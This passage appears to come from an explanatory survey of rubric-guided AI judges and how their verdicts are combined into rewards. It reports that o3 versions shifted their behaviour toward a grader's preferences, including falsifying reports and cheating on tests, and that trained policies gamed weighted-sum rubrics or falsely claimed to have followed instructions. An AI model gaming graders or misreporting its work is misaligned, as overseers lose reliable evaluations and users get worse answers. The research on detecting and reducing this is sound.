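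The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader preferred. The same trend appeared in a test about falsifying reports and in harmless choices, such as between single and double quotation marks in code. Behaviour changed much less during training when the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders and did not mention a grader, so the growing sensitivity was specific to the grader. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

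This experiment needs no human ratings of quality, because breaking a promise is directly observable. It doesn't compare kinds of judge, though. The grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, and the results come mostly from coding tasks with planted beliefs. They apply to unfinished versions of o3, not the model OpenAI released.

If other policies behave this way, a gold judge becomes less useful as a check, since a policy may also work out what that judge scores highly. Reading the policy's reasoning would help only partly. On tests designed to reveal this behaviour, two of the o3 versions mentioned their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

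## Letting the model judge single criteria and a formula combine them

Meehl distinguished the kind of data from the way of combining them. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer sorted the published comparisons by both, and found that formulas combined information better than clinicians did, regardless of who had collected it. But formulas did best when they included clinicians' observations as well as test scores. This suggests a compromise in which experts observe and a formula combines what they report.

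Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease tested this compromise. A formula that combined three pathologists' ratings of nine features of each biopsy slide predicted survival better than their overall ratings did. So the pathologists could see useful signs but did not combine them well. The comparison favoured the formula somewhat, because Einhorn fitted it to survival times, while the pathologists were rating severity.

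Many developers now have an AI judge rule on each criterion in a rubric, then use a formula to turn the verdicts into a reward.

### Adding up the verdicts

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the judge checks an answer against four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Explains when a fever needs urgent care | 4 | Met |
| Asks how old the baby is | 3 | Not met |
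| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | Met |
| Mentions fluids | 1 | Met |

The usual formula is a weighted sum, with 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one it does not:

reward = Σ (weight × verdict) / Σ weights

This answer earns (4 + 2 + 1) / 10, or 0.70. With equal weights it would earn 3/4, or 0.75. If it had failed the first criterion instead of the second, the weighted reward would be 0.60, but the equal-weight reward would still be 0.75. Equal weights made Dawes's formulas only slightly less accurate when the cues rose and fell together, but a rubric's criteria don't necessarily do that.

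The judge can rule on each criterion without seeing the others. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, gives its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, an answer and one criterion at a time, and the judge returns only pass or fail. The judge can run code to check a company valuation or a commission calculation. A formula then combines the 15 verdicts. Judging each criterion separately stops the judge from excusing a failure on one because the answer did well on another, but if the formula is a weighted sum, passes on other criteria may still offset the failure.

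Rubric totals are often only part of a reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search for documents and write research reports. A judge scored each criterion from 0 to 4, and the weighted average made up half of the reward. Format and citations each counted for 20%, and use of the search tool for 10%. A report with a rubric score of 0.70 and full marks on everything else would earn 0.85.

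### Who sets the weights

Designers usually choose the weights in advance, but they can also fit them to human ratings. In *LLM-Rubric* (2024), Hashemi and colleagues had a language model answer nine questions about each conversation between a person and an AI assistant, on qualities such as naturalness and conciseness. The model gave a probability for each possible rating on each question. A small neural network then learned to predict human judges' overall satisfaction from these probabilities. The network's typical error was below 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, about half that of the unadjusted language model.

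That result supports fitting the formula to people's ratings when a developer has them. But some of the gain may come from matching the raters' scale rather than from weighing the nine qualities better. Matching the scale also greatly improved the judges of learners' essays. The test also used fixed conversations, so no policy could exploit the formula.

A third option is to let the judge weigh the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compared a weighted sum (explicit aggregation) with a single overall score from a judge that had read the whole rubric (implicit aggregation). It also found that rubrics gave stable rewards with both small and large judges, which is useful if a smaller judge has to score millions of answers.

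Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, keep a fixed formula but stop minor qualities from making up for a broken rule. Their rubrics contain hard rules, such as a word limit, and principles, such as vivid language. The judge can run a program to count the words. It marks each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle from 0 to 100:

score = hard rules met + (average principle score / 101)

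An answer that meets three hard rules and averages 40 on the principles scores 3.40. One that meets two hard rules and averages 95 scores 2.94. The principles always add less than 1 to the score, so a high average on them can't make up for meeting one fewer hard rule. But meeting one hard rule can still make up for failing another.

Their 4-billion-parameter judge chose the better answer more often, on average, than pairwise rubric judges with 8 billion parameters, and it trained better policies. But accuracy on fixed pairs was again a poor guide to training. The most accurate pairwise rubric judge trained a policy that simply claimed to have followed the instructions, and that policy did worse than the untrained model on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions.

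### Higher totals, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains on weighted sums. The researchers used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, training a separate policy for each of four domains, and repeated each main run three times. The results below are for the 4-billion model.

In science, the policy's coverage of the points an answer should contain rose from 51.8 to 62.9 out of 100. But in a check on 100 of the test questions per run, the share of answers that avoided repetition and unhelpful material fell by 35 to 36 percentage points.

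It is less clear whether the science answers became worse overall. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared whole answers without a rubric, it preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs and the untrained model in only 3. But GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 151 pairs and the trained policy in 15. DeepSeek apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the drawback of extra length.

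The medical results are worse. The researchers measured coverage with HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. They measured what they call appropriateness with other HealthBench criteria, written by physicians and not used in training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and tracked it, appropriateness dropped by about 20 points in the first 50 of 300 steps.

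One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that any advice to seek emergency care should not be buried in a long answer.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets of criteria, so the opposite results come from differences between the criteria, not from a change of judge. But the size of the fall does depend on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek and 8.2 with a model from the same family as the training judge. In an earlier check, DeepSeek agreed slightly less with physicians' verdicts than the physicians agreed with each other. No clinicians rated the trained policies' answers.

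### What the sum leaves out

One medical training prompt came from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing the urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, or 4.3% of the total. Stating that the pain followed a car accident has a weight of 8, or 3.4%, although the user has just said so. Choosing the right warning signs takes medical knowledge, so the policy can raise its reward most easily by meeting simpler criteria, such as repeating what the user said.

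The sum also leaves out anything that has no criterion. If no criterion penalises needless tests or long digressions, the policy loses no reward for them, and each extra paragraph may happen to satisfy another criterion. A bloated answer can therefore earn a higher reward than a concise one even when the judge is right about every criterion.

The researchers checked these incentives before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. The table gives the average change in reward, in points out of 100:

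| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a listed item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer, keeping its meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that loses its key advice and gains one unexplained term scores about six points higher. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised the score by 22.7 points. In science, naming an item earned nothing, because the criteria require things such as a derivation, but unrequested material still earned 10.8 points. This fits with the science answers becoming both more complete and more redundant.

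Einhorn's formula did not have this problem, because a biopsy slide does not change in response to the formula.

### Testing the repair

The last column of the table shows the researchers' proposed fix, ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all the criteria in it. Each description also specifies a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

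This changes which improvements pay best. Suppose a group holds half of the rubric's total weight, divided equally among three criteria. The policy meets two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, independently of each other. In an all-or-nothing group, the gain from improving one criterion is

gain = group's share of the weight × increase in that criterion's probability × probability of meeting the others

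| Improvement | Gain under a weighted sum | Gain in an all-or-nothing group |
|---|---|---|
| An easy criterion, from 90% to 100% | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| The hard criterion, from 20% to 30% | 1.7 points | 4.1 points |

The sum rewards both improvements equally, so training doesn't favor the hard one. In the group, the hard criterion is worth more than four times as much as the other.

The researchers trained medical policies with several versions of the reward:

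| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
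| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum with an added criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with the added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Neither better weights nor shorter answers helped. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum lost, with slightly higher coverage. But a single overall score did equally well without grouping or failure clauses. In medicine, then, the benefit came from no longer adding up separate verdicts, and ProRubric's particular design mattered little.

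Both alternatives leave some of the weighing to the judge, since even in ProRubric the judge gives one verdict for each group. Einhorn's result would suggest doing the opposite. A fixed sum may still be better for grading finished answers, but a policy trained on it can learn which items are easy to satisfy.

ProRubric's design mattered more in science, where the researchers measured appropriateness with four general criteria, including one on redundancy. The weighted sum lowered this score by 11.2 points and ProRubric by 3.7. An overall score, or grouping without rewriting, recovered at most 3.2 points. In creative writing, the weighted sum raised the score by 16.0 points and ProRubric by 24.3, so rubric totals do not always make answers worse. On the science questions, ProRubric was slightly worse than the weighted sum at covering every point, which would matter to a user who wants an exhaustive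 list.

ProRubric only partly fixes the problem because it still adds up its groups. Merging everything into one group removes that sum, but in about two-thirds of the sets of answers, every answer then received the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal from those sets. Even with ProRubric, the trained model's medical answers were three times as long as the untrained model's and less appropriate. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the ProRubric-trained model's medical answers, but GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model's.

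Under the added criterion, an answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it helped the weighted sum almost as much as grouping did, which confirms that part of the problem was a criterion missing from the list. But it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so the researchers don't count its effect as part of their method.

Training by imitation avoided the medical problem. When a model was trained to copy existing answers, each the best of six by rubric score, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about as high as with ProRubric. Picking the best of six optimizes against a rubric much less than hundreds of rounds of reinforcement learning do, although the copied answers may also have been better to begin with. However, the 8-billion-parameter model trained by imitation lost 12 points on a test of difficult science questions,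 on which ProRubric gained 7.

### What developers use

Some leading developers have moved from scalar reward models to judges guided by rubrics. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek used rules or test cases to check answers where possible and a trained reward model to judge the rest. The preference data for that model already included written reasoning behind each reward, which DeepSeek says reduced reward hacking on some tasks.

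*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model and judges answers using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek says this makes the scores "highly robust" and requires few human annotations. But its account of the method gives no figures for the same policy trained with a scalar reward model, and does not explain how verdicts on separate criteria are combined into one reward.

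*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a similar system for creative writing and open-ended questions. The model compares its own answers in pairs, using general rubrics about the assistant's values, rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics people wrote for particular instructions. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the model may weigh the others against its "internal priors". The model therefore combines the verdicts itself, without a fixed formula.

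Moonshot also keeps training the judge on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, hoping this will improve its judgment of essays and stories. Moonshot credits the whole system with broad improvements but does not compare it with a scalar model or a weighted sum. It uses a separate check to find answers that falsely claim to have followed instructions, a trick that Liu and Wang's comparison policy learned.

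Its successor, *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, its judge writes a rubric and then ranks the answers through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. They add that none of the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 states whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

These reports show that rubric-guided judges work well enough to train leading models, but are weak evidence that such judges do better than scalar reward models, because each developer also changed many other things. A policy that judges itself could also reward its own mistakes, much as the reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment shared the gold judge's flaws.

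A smaller study, *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), tested a policy that judges its own answers against rubrics. It reports better results on hard tasks with fewer training resources, but only on HealthBench, whose usual score measures coverage. In the medical experiment, that score rose while appropriateness fell by half, so the gains in this study may also come with less appropriate answers.
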